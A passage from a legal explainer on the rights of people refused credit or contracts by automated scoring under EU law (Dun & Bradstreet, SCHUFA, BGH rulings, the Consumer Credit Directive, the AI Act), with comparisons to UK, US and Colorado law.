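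## A refused phone contract in Vienna: what EU law makes a scoring company explain

The FCA's participants all received a letter explaining the decision, but some companies resist explaining theirs at all. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman because an automated assessment by a scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which identifies her only as CK, ruled on her case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. This was more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled that the scoring company owed her a better explanation.

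### A good score and a refusal

CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes automated decisions about them of the kind Article 22 restricts. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK that information, and the company appealed, citing a trade secret. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that this explanation did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score.

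The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already explained enough, although CK had been told nothing new since the ruling. She took the city to court. The judges at Vienna's Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, even though the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as a bad risk even for €10 a month.

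### What the court's expert wanted her to see

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert considered the first four items listed below to be the minimum, and added the fifth so that CK could verify the others.

| Item | What CK could do with it |
|---|---|
| Her own data, such as date of birth, address and sex | Look for wrong entries |
| The mathematical formula | Recalculate her score |
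| The value she received for each factor | See what counted for and against her |
| The intervals within which different data earn the same value | See how different she would have to be to get another value |
| A list of scores from the six months before and the six months after hers, calculated by the same rule | Check that the company really used that rule |

The last two items are information about people similar to CK. Suppose she is 39, and the company gives 10 points to everyone aged 31 to 40 and 16 points to everyone aged 41 to 50. From the intervals, she learns that an otherwise identical woman of 34 would get the same score and one of 41 would get six points more, whether or not such women exist. The list of scores covers real people, some of whom may resemble CK closely. If one of them had the same data but a different score, the company could not have applied the same rule to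 both.

Neither item includes anyone's payment record. If every score on the list matched the formula, CK would know that the company had described its rule truthfully, but not whether people like her pay their phone bills. The Vienna court wanted her to be able to verify the explanation, and an explanation can be accurate even if the decision is wrong.

### A right to an explanation

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. For automated decisions, this right is mainly meant to let them use their rights under Article 22(3), including the right to contest the decision. Those rights don't fully protect someone who can't understand the reasons for a decision before contesting it.

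The GDPR's articles never mention an explanation of the decision. Those words come from Recital 71, which the Court used to interpret Article 15.

The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, even if its system is complex. It can't just hand over a formula or describe every step of the calculation, because few people could follow either. The second item on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself.

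The Court suggested that the Vienna court could instead find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, or something very close to it. The Court left the choice to the Vienna judges, so the judgment doesn't oblige every scoring company to provide such explanations. It also doesn't specify who chooses the variations.

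CK's right to check her own data comes from another part of Article 15(1), which gives her access to it. The Court also said that if the company had sent the operator a different credit profile from the one it showed CK, she is entitled to see the one it sent and to an explanation of why the two scores differ.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Companies often refuse to explain a score because doing so would reveal a trade secret, and a list like the one the expert wanted also contains other people's personal data. Under the judgment, a company that raises either objection must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow a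 rule that decides this in advance.

This procedure removes one obstacle to using real neighbours as evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues worried that showing an applicant similar people's files would invade those people's privacy, but a judge can inspect the files without passing them on. However, the judge inspects them to decide what the applicant may see. None of the Vienna court's questions concerned whether similar customers had paid their bills, which CK would need to know to show that the operator should have accepted her.

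### What the suggested explanation can prove

The Court wants explanations to let applicants contest decisions, but the kind it suggests describes how similar applicants would be treated. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that she would have passed at 41, she would learn how the company treats 41-year-olds. By Freiesleben and colleagues' first theorem, this can at most reveal an error in a similar case. It can't show whether her own refusal was wrong, just as it couldn't show this for Anna or Ben.

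Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a company which offers only such explanations has not done enough to comply with the GDPR. This goes further than the judgment, which allows a national court to accept a statement about variations as a sufficient explanation. The two positions are compatible if the right to contest requires a company to provide more than the right to an explanation does. But the duty to provide that extra evidence would then have to come from Article 22 rather than Article 15(1)(h), and the Court was not asked what Article 22 requires a company to provide.

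The Court's suggestion can still help an applicant, because an explanation doesn't have to prove the whole case. If CK learns that she would have passed with an address in another district, and she does live there, she has found an error in her file. If she learns that she would have passed as a man, she has the kind of evidence that would have won the Finnish case. She could realistically ask about this, since the expert mentioned sex among the data the company processed.

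A statement about how a similar applicant would have fared can also show that the company's explanation is false. Suppose the company says it weights three factors equally, and it rates CK's age at 90 out of 100, her time at her present address at 80 and her district at 40. Equal weighting would give her a score of 70, and the operator accepts anyone above 60. But the company actually gives the district 80% of the weight and the other factors 10% each, so she scores 49 and the operator refuses her. The company then tells her, truthfully, that she would have passed with a district rated at 60, which would have brought her score to 65. This contradicts the claim of equal weighting, under which she would have passed with her actual district.

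CK could make this argument without knowing anyone's payment record. It would get her a true explanation and perhaps reveal how heavily the company relies on where people live. It would not show that the operator should have given her the contract, because the score of 49 might be a good estimate of her risk.

### One company has the model, another the threshold

The operator refused CK a phone contract, using a score from Dun & Bradstreet. For years, scoring companies could argue that they made no decisions, while their clients knew little about how the companies calculated the scores. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on German scoring law, compares the applicant's position to a game of ping-pong in which the bank and the credit bureau each point to the other.

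The Court of Justice largely ended this on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, known as SCHUFA after the German credit bureau. According to cep's *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, the court ruled that calculating a score is already a decision under Article 22 if granting credit depends decisively on it. In the English wording, the lender must "draw strongly" on the score. The bureau then owes the applicant an explanation, even though someone else sends the refusal.

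The woman in that case applied for a €5,000 loan from TeamBank in July 2018. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA gave the bank a score of 85.96% for her, in the category "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused the loan. She had no negative entries in SCHUFA's records.

Whether a score of 85.96% justifies a refusal depends on the bank's threshold. If the score is her probability of repaying, a bank that requires 80% should approve her, and one that requires 90% should refuse. SCHUFA can tell her that some change in her file would have raised her score to 88%, but she won't know whether that would have got her the loan unless the bank reveals its threshold.

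An applicant therefore needs information from both companies. The bureau has the model and most of the data, and the lender has the threshold and any further checks it made. Without the threshold, she can't tell how large an error in the score would have made her refusal wrong. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data-protection authority, records a later case in which a man complained about both the credit bureau KSV1870 and the energy supplier that had used its score.

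### Explaining the score while keeping the evidence secret

The German case returned to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which ruled on 19 November 2025. Until then, SCHUFA had told people little about how it scored them. According to Blasek's (2025) slides for a German law conference, it usually gave a rough account of the method, such as the words "logistic regression", and didn't say which entries counted or how much.

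The Wiesbaden court required far more. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must tell the applicant which kinds of data it used and why they help predict repayment. It must rank them by influence on her score, say whether her neighbourhood played a part, and explain how changes to individual entries would have altered the result. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026) adds that the explanation must address her own case, not just give general information. The court ordered the data-protection authority in Hesse to take action against SCHUFA, but let the authority decide how.

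The bank had used a scorecard made for this loan product, which attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans. SCHUFA answered that such borrowers default more often. This was true of the group but didn't explain why this applicant, who had met her mortgage commitments, scored so badly.

However, the court let SCHUFA keep secret its formula, the make-up of its comparison groups and those groups' repayment histories. An applicant would most like to have the histories, since similar people's repayment records distinguished Ben from Anna. She learns how SCHUFA would have scored slightly different people, but not how often people like her repaid. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, she could ask a court to examine the records, but she would first have to persuade it that they are part of the explanation she is owed.

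### Proving that the score led to the refusal

The SCHUFA judgment meant that applicants now had to show that the lender had drawn strongly on the score, and German courts disagreed about how they could do so. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a March 2025 ruling in which the Bamberg Regional Court inferred this reliance from banks' letters and the commercial use of scores. Several higher courts were stricter.

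Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), settled this on 21 October 2026. The case concerned a man who had received a table of all the scores SCHUFA had sent out about him in a year. In *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, a lawyer's summary of the ruling, Pfitzer (2026) reports that the man's probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in answer to queries from the same bank, with no explanation. The appeal court in Dresden had ruled partly in his favour. The BGH set that ruling aside and sent the case back because the Dresden judges had considered it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed him.

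But the BGH also made harm much easier to prove. An applicant only has to show that the bureau sent a company his score and that a decision went against him at around the same time. The court then presumes that the decision relied heavily on the score unless the bureau shows otherwise. The bureau can't do that just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to check creditworthiness themselves. Hubrig calls this the lightning-and-thunder rule, because a refusal that closely follows a score is probably connected to it.

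If the applicant succeeds, the bureau has to explain how it rates each kind of data and how it weighs them against one another. It also has to explain anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores. The spread in this man's scores needs explaining, but it does little to show whether any refusal was wrong. A lender that wants an 80% chance of being paid would refuse him whether his score was 2.13% or 22.43%.

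Austrian law looks stricter at first. On 11 June 2026 the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a ruling that a man was entitled to an explanation, because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a particular decision affecting him. A mail-order company had checked his credit rating in April 2019, and a bad rating could lead it to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. The lower court thought this possibility was enough. The credit bureau objected that this reasoning would cover any case in which it had "somehow, somewhere, sometime" contributed to an automated decision about him, and the higher court agreed.

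The two courts differ less than they seem to, since both require a decision against the applicant. The German presumption links a refusal to a score, but it doesn't establish that there was a refusal. CK would have no difficulty in either country, because the operator refused her a contract and gave the score as its reason.

Hubrig criticises the BGH for granting a full explanation only once someone has lost a loan or a flat. This is a serious drawback for people who want to correct a misleading score before they apply. It matters less for contesting a decision, because the decision must already have been made. Anyone can still ask to see their data at any time. The BGH's approach also excludes the "basic score" that SCHUFA calculates for people's own information, if SCHUFA does in fact never send this score to anyone else.

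### Bans, damages and a fine

Authorities and courts have also penalised companies for how they make these decisions. On 11 March 2025, twelve days after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) wrote to Austria's finance trade. It warned that a company can be at fault even if it does not realise it is breaking the GDPR, provided it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful. It also offered to discuss a code of conduct for credit scoring.

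PPC Land reports that in August 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ordered KSV1870 to explain the scoring procedure it had actually used. A month later, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the data-protection authority went further in the energy supplier's case and prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the complainant's score for use in automated decisions unless he consents.

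In Germany, the Bremen Regional Court awarded €1,000 to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his SCHUFA score, as IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* describes. Hamburg's data-protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025 for automatically refusing credit cards to customers with good credit and failing to explain the refusals properly when asked.

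None of these applicants had to prove that they would have paid, which makes such claims much easier to win than an argument about the true probability of repayment. But a fine goes to the state, and a ban on scoring doesn't require anyone to offer the applicant a contract.

### New German rules and a score people can calculate

Germany has since added a provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The GDPR allows a country to authorise automated decisions that Article 22 would otherwise prohibit, provided that the law also protects the people concerned. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, welcomed the attempt to create legal certainty after the SCHUFA judgment but objected that the draft of early 2026 banned all use of address data. Under such a ban, an explanation that mentioned an applicant's district would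 give her grounds for complaint, as the points for sex did in the Finnish case.

The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) proposed that the law go further and treat scores as decisive, in principle, for every company that uses them. The BGH's presumption now gives applicants part of what that proposal would have given them.

SCHUFA has also been introducing a new score since spring 2026. The old system drew on more than 250 possible factors, while the new one uses twelve criteria with published points that people can add up themselves. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) deals with complaints about the new score's transparency.

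If SCHUFA's points table works as announced, an applicant can calculate her own score, and the score any similar applicant would get, without asking SCHUFA. She could find out in minutes what CK spent years in court trying to learn. But the table shows only how SCHUFA rates people, not how many people with each total repaid, so she couldn't use it to tell whether SCHUFA gives too few points for some criterion.

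### Does the GDPR cover the other evidence?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to the evidence that can reverse a decision, though they present this as an interpretation, using words such as "arguably". The case for access to one's own data is strong because the Court of Justice confirmed that Article 15 lets people check whether their data is correct, but the other claims are less certain.

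Predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about an applicant, has the weakest support. Freiesleben and colleagues think an explanation should include how uncertain the decision is, and so how far such models disagree. They cite the passage of Recital 71 on minimising errors. Arguments from that recital can succeed, since the Court has relied on it, but the Court used a passage about what a person should receive, and the one on errors is about what a company should do. The Court also limited the explanation to the procedure "actually applied", which doesn't cover models the lender could have trained but didn't.

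The BGH's ruling is a further obstacle. According to Pfitzer, it held that the right of access doesn't cover how scientifically reliable a scoring model is, or how much a lender can learn from a particular score. The share of equally good models that give conflicting results for an applicant seems to be this kind of information.

An applicant has a better claim if the company actually ran several models on her data and got different results. If the Vienna court confirms that Dun & Bradstreet's two assessments of CK differ, the company has to explain why. SCHUFA may have to explain why one man's scores for one bank varied tenfold. The GDPR may therefore cover disagreement between existing scores, though probably not disagreement with models that a company would have to train just for the comparison.

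What-if access has more support, because the Court of Justice suggested telling people how variations in their data would have changed the result, and the Wiesbaden court required SCHUFA to do so. But Freiesleben and colleagues want the applicant, rather than the company, to choose which variations to test, and neither court called for that. An applicant could reasonably argue that a company must answer her specific questions if its own examples leave her unable to contest the decision, since the explanation is meant to help her contest it.

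Freiesleben and colleagues base their claim about further evidence on the right to express one's point of view. That right would mean little if the company could ignore the evidence an applicant sent, but Article 22 doesn't say how much weight the company must give that evidence.

It is also unclear who should review the applicant's evidence. When the score itself is the decision, the applicant contests it with the bureau, which can correct the score but can't grant the loan. The lender can, but it may reply that it only followed the score. An applicant with good evidence should send it to both.

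## The EU right to have a credit decision reviewed, and how other laws compare

A lender that relied on a credit bureau's score can try to send a refused applicant back to the bureau. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), has made that harder since it began to apply on 20 November 2026. Article 18 lets an applicant ask the lender itself to review both its assessment of her creditworthiness and its decision on the loan.

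According to the European Parliament's summary, *Consumer credits* (2023), the directive covers loans below €200 and buy-now-pay-later products. It doesn't cover loans above €100,000 or loans for buying land or buildings. The Finnish man who wanted building materials on credit could use the directive today, but Aisha, whose mortgage application failed because of a wrong debt ratio, could not. CK couldn't use it either, because a phone service that the customer pays for month by month isn't a credit agreement.

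A directive requires member states to change their own laws, so an applicant relies on her country's version. The states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt these laws and until 20 November 2026 to apply them. If her state is late, she generally can't enforce the directive against a private lender. A court would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and she might have a claim for damages against the state.

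### Almost any credit check counts

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on" automated processing. Article 18(8) of the directive applies whenever the assessment "involves" such processing, which Górski considers a much easier condition to meet.

Suppose a loan officer receives a bureau's score, reads the application, talks to the applicant and refuses her. Under the GDPR, the applicant has to argue that the officer drew strongly on the score, and German courts disagreed for years about how to prove that. The directive requires only that a computer produced the score. Even a program that only divides her debts by her income processes her data automatically, so the rule will cover nearly all lenders.

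Under paragraph 9, a lender that refuses her must tell her without delay and say if the assessment relied on automated processing. It must also inform her of her right to a human assessment and explain how to contest the decision.

Paragraph 8 then gives her a right to human intervention, which lets her obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, state her own view and request a review. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.

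Górski points out that this could mean anything from a notice that the lender used AI to a set of mathematical formulas. He thinks lenders owe applicants a justification, and he compares the bank to a court. A Polish judge who relies on an expert's opinion can't justify a judgment just by saying that the expert decided the case, so a bank shouldn't be able to justify its decision just by pointing to a scoring agency.

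Górski's reading would matter a great deal to Ben, the safe applicant whom the one-feature lender refused. The lender can explain his refusal and Anna's in the same words, but its repayment records justify only hers. But the directive uses the word "explanation", so lenders will presumably argue for a less demanding duty.

### No evidence needed to start a review

Under the directive, an applicant can request a review without showing or even alleging an error, so the triggering standard for consumer credit is close to zero. Anna can have her refusal reviewed without mentioning the lender's mistakes about similar people, and other applicants can get a review even if the lender has made no mistakes about people like them.

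The directive says that the applicant may "request and obtain" an explanation, but only that she may "request" a review. This difference gives a lender only a weak argument for refusing a review, because paragraph 8 opens by giving her the right to "request and obtain" human intervention, and the review is part of that intervention. A right to request a review would also add nothing if the lender could freely decline, since anyone can ask.

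The more serious weakness is that the lender reviews its own decision. Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a different member of staff to carry it out.

### Three ways to carry out a review

The directive doesn't specify what the reviewer must do. She could run the model again, check the data, or assess the applicant from scratch. The table shows the result of each approach for Anna, Ben, and the applicant in the FCA's experiment whose file contained a false debt-collection account, assuming the reviewer makes no mistakes.

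| What the reviewer does | Anna: correct refusal, errors nearby | Ben: wrong refusal, accurate file | FCA applicant: false debt on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the same model on the same file | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Corrects the file and runs the model again | Refuses | Refuses | Approves |
| Assesses the applicant afresh | Refuses | Approves | Approves |

Rerunning the same model on the same file is pointless because it will normally give the same answer. If the lender has retrained the model, the answer may change, but the applicant has only had a second draw from the models the lender might have used. Rerunning a model also seems unlikely to count as human intervention.

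Paragraph 3 provides a firm basis for checking the file. It requires the lender to use relevant and accurate information about the applicant's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and to verify it, where necessary with documents that can be checked independently. Paragraph 4 requires the lender to keep a record of the information. A reviewer who found the false debt could hardly uphold a refusal based on it.

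But paragraph 3 is about the information, and Ben's information is correct. His refusal is wrong because of what the model infers from it, so he needs a reviewer who will question the model. The directive's wording supports that kind of review. Paragraph 8 lets him ask for a review of "the assessment" and the decision, not just the data. Paragraph 9 calls this a right to "human assessment", and paragraph 1 requires assessments to be thorough. His right to state his view would also achieve little if the reviewer could only correct his data.

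A fresh assessment is therefore the most natural reading, but the rules have applied for only about two weeks, so courts have not had time to confirm it. Even with a fresh assessment, the result for Ben depends on how the reviewer does it. If she looks only at his file and his score of 0.40, she may see no reason to disagree with the model. To find one, she has to compare him with the people at 0.74 who repaid.

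### How strong does the applicant's case have to be?

Article 18 does not specify when the lender must reverse a refusal. The closest guidance is a set of guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that the EU's data-protection board has endorsed. Under them, a reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data, including anything new the applicant sends. Because the directive also refers to human intervention, a court could reasonably expect the same of a lender's reviewer.

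Górski lists what a company should explain under the guidelines, such as why it considers certain kinds of data relevant and what statistics it used to build a profile. But the guidelines don't specify how likely an error has to be before the company must change its decision, so for now the lender decides how much evidence is enough to overturn its own refusal.

### Why an approved neighbour doesn't help Anna

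Suppose Anna tells the reviewer that the lender approved an almost identical applicant at 0.26. Under paragraph 6, a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. Anna has a 20% chance of repaying, so a reviewer who discovers this cannot approve her out of goodwill, however many mistakes the lender has made about other people.

If anything, paragraph 6 suggests that the mistake was to approve her neighbour. The lender might deny even that, because the paragraph refers to the result of the assessment, and the model gave the neighbour a score of 0.52. The better criticism is that an assessment is not thorough if it estimates someone's chance of repaying at twice its real value.

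The lender can't make the two cases equal by taking away the neighbour's loan. Paragraph 7 forbids it to cancel a credit agreement or make its terms worse for the borrower because it assessed the borrower badly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. The neighbour keeps her loan, Anna still has none, and the lender can correct only how it treats later applicants.

Paragraph 6 is also of limited use to Ben. It forbids lending in some circumstances but never requires it, and it doesn't define "likely". An applicant with a 70% chance of repaying is likely to repay in the ordinary sense of the word, but a lender with an 80% threshold can refuse her without breaking this rule, so she can't use it to challenge the threshold.

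### When the lender looked only at credit history

Anna may have a better argument under paragraph 11, which prohibits basing a creditworthiness assessment exclusively on credit history. If her recorded number, 0.20, summarizes past debts and payments and the lender looked at nothing else, the lender broke this rule, even though refusal is correct given that number.

A proper assessment could then change the correct decision. Of 100 people at Anna's point, 20 would repay. Suppose the lender also looks at income and finds that 20 of the 100 have high, steady earnings. If 12 of those 20 would repay, their chance of repaying is 60%, and a lender with a threshold of 50% should approve them. Only 8 of the other 80 would repay, so the lender should still refuse them. Anna doesn't know which group she is in, but she is entitled to have the lender find out.

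This argument doesn't depend on the lender's errors about other people or require the applicant to prove that she would repay. It would also help someone like the FCA's applicant with an income of £180,000, whom a lender refused because of a single debt-collection account. An EU lender that did the same might reply that its model considers other facts about other customers, but the directive is concerned with how the lender assessed this applicant.

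The Finnish lender's old method would fail as well, because paragraph 3 now requires lenders to base their assessments on income and expenses.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the company that used it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

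Article 86 requires only this explanation. The company doesn't have to hear her reply, correct her data or review the decision, so a lender could comply fully and still refuse Ben.

Article 86(3) limits the article to cases where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that Article 86 is irrelevant to credit scoring because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides a right to an explanation. That is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but the directive doesn't cover mortgages. Suppose a bank employee refuses Aisha a mortgage after considering an AI system's score and several other factors. The GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply, because the employee made the decision. Article 86 could still apply, since it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

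It is doubtful whether she could use the Article 86 right yet. In June 2026 EU governments adopted amendments to the AI Act (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The amendments took effect in July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, and most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, so she could argue that her right already exists. But the bank may well succeed in arguing that the rules defining a high-risk system belong to the postponed chapter, and that until they apply there is no such system for her to ask about.

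For most refused borrowers, the delay matters little. The directive already entitles them to an explanation, and to a review as well.

### The plan to rewrite Article 22

The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22. The present version gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. The proposed version says that companies may make such decisions, but only on one of the same three grounds. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon a general ban.

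The proposed change to the contract ground would have had more practical effect. At present, an applicant can argue that an automated refusal wasn't "necessary" for a loan contract because an employee could have made the decision. The Commission's version would have removed that argument by applying the ground whether or not a human could have made the decision. But it replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and kept the right to contest in the third, so an applicant could still have argued that the decision was wrong.

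EU governments in the Council at first seemed to reject this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from the Council's February 2026 draft. The June draft (Council of the EU, 2026) partly restored them. It kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions and the right to contest them, but stated that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

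Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised the Council's drafts from the opposite side, for cutting the binding text and lengthening the recitals, which gives regulators more power to interpret the law. This affects how secure a change would be for an applicant, because a lender could rely directly on a sentence in Article 22, while a recital would only help a court decide what "necessary" means.

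Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position the governments agreed in October, and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027. The existing Article 22 stays in force in the meantime, and KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that every line of the package could still change. The package would not amend the Consumer Credit Directive, so borrowers would keep their right to a review whatever happens to Article 22.

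### A change to the right of access

Another part of the package could matter more to someone preparing a challenge. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if the person was abusing her rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Aisha wants to see her file so that she can get a mortgage, and a bank might have argued that this has nothing to do with protecting her data.

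The Council's June draft would protect her better. It would require the company to demonstrate that she had an abusive intention, and gives examples such as offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Checking her file before contesting a refusal is nothing like that. The draft also says that the right of access should help people exercise their other GDPR rights, including the rights to correct their data and contest a decision.

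### Britain, the United States and Colorado

Other legal systems divide these rights differently. The table compares what a refused applicant can challenge in each.

| Law | Her data | The model | The decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, as part of the review | She can ask for an explanation of its logic | Review on request |
| GDPR | Yes | She can ask how it processed her data | Yes, if fully automated |
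| AI Act, Article 86 | No | She can ask what role it played | No |
| UK data-protection law | Yes | She can ask how it processed her data | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved |
| US federal credit law | Yes, usually through the credit bureau | She gets the main reasons for refusal | No general right |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Yes | She gets the main reasons for refusal | Appeal, with human review where technically feasible |

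Britain has already relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A lender no longer needs a contract, consent or a special law to automate a significant decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. But it has to tell the applicant about the decision and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

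These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. If a British loan officer genuinely considers the application along with a score, the applicant has no right under these articles to contest the refusal. An applicant in the EU could still request a review under Article 18, because the assessment involved automated processing. A British applicant can correct her data whether or not the safeguards apply. If a credit bureau won't remove an entry she disputes, she can have it add a notice of correction of up to 200 words to her file, though the notice won't affect the output of a model that uses only numerical data.

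American federal law concentrates on reasons and data. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an applicant must either give her the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. She can learn from them what led to the refusal, but not whether it was right.

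The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute an entry with the bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate and must remove what it can't verify. Neither law gives her a general right to make the lender reconsider, even after the bureau removes a false debt. She can sue the lender over the refusal itself if the lender discriminated against her.

Colorado's AI law, passed in 2024, comes closest to the European directive. When an AI system contributes substantially to a refusal, the lender must state the main reasons and how the system contributed. The applicant can correct wrong data and appeal, and a person must hear the appeal if technically feasible. Some banks already subject to equivalent rules from their regulators are exempt. Like the directive, the law doesn't specify what evidence an applicant needs to win.

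Colorado postponed the law from February to June 2026, and lawmakers then began rewriting it. The 2024 text is therefore useful as an example of the rights a legislature can offer applicants, but it is a less reliable guide to what a person refused credit in Denver can demand in December 2026.
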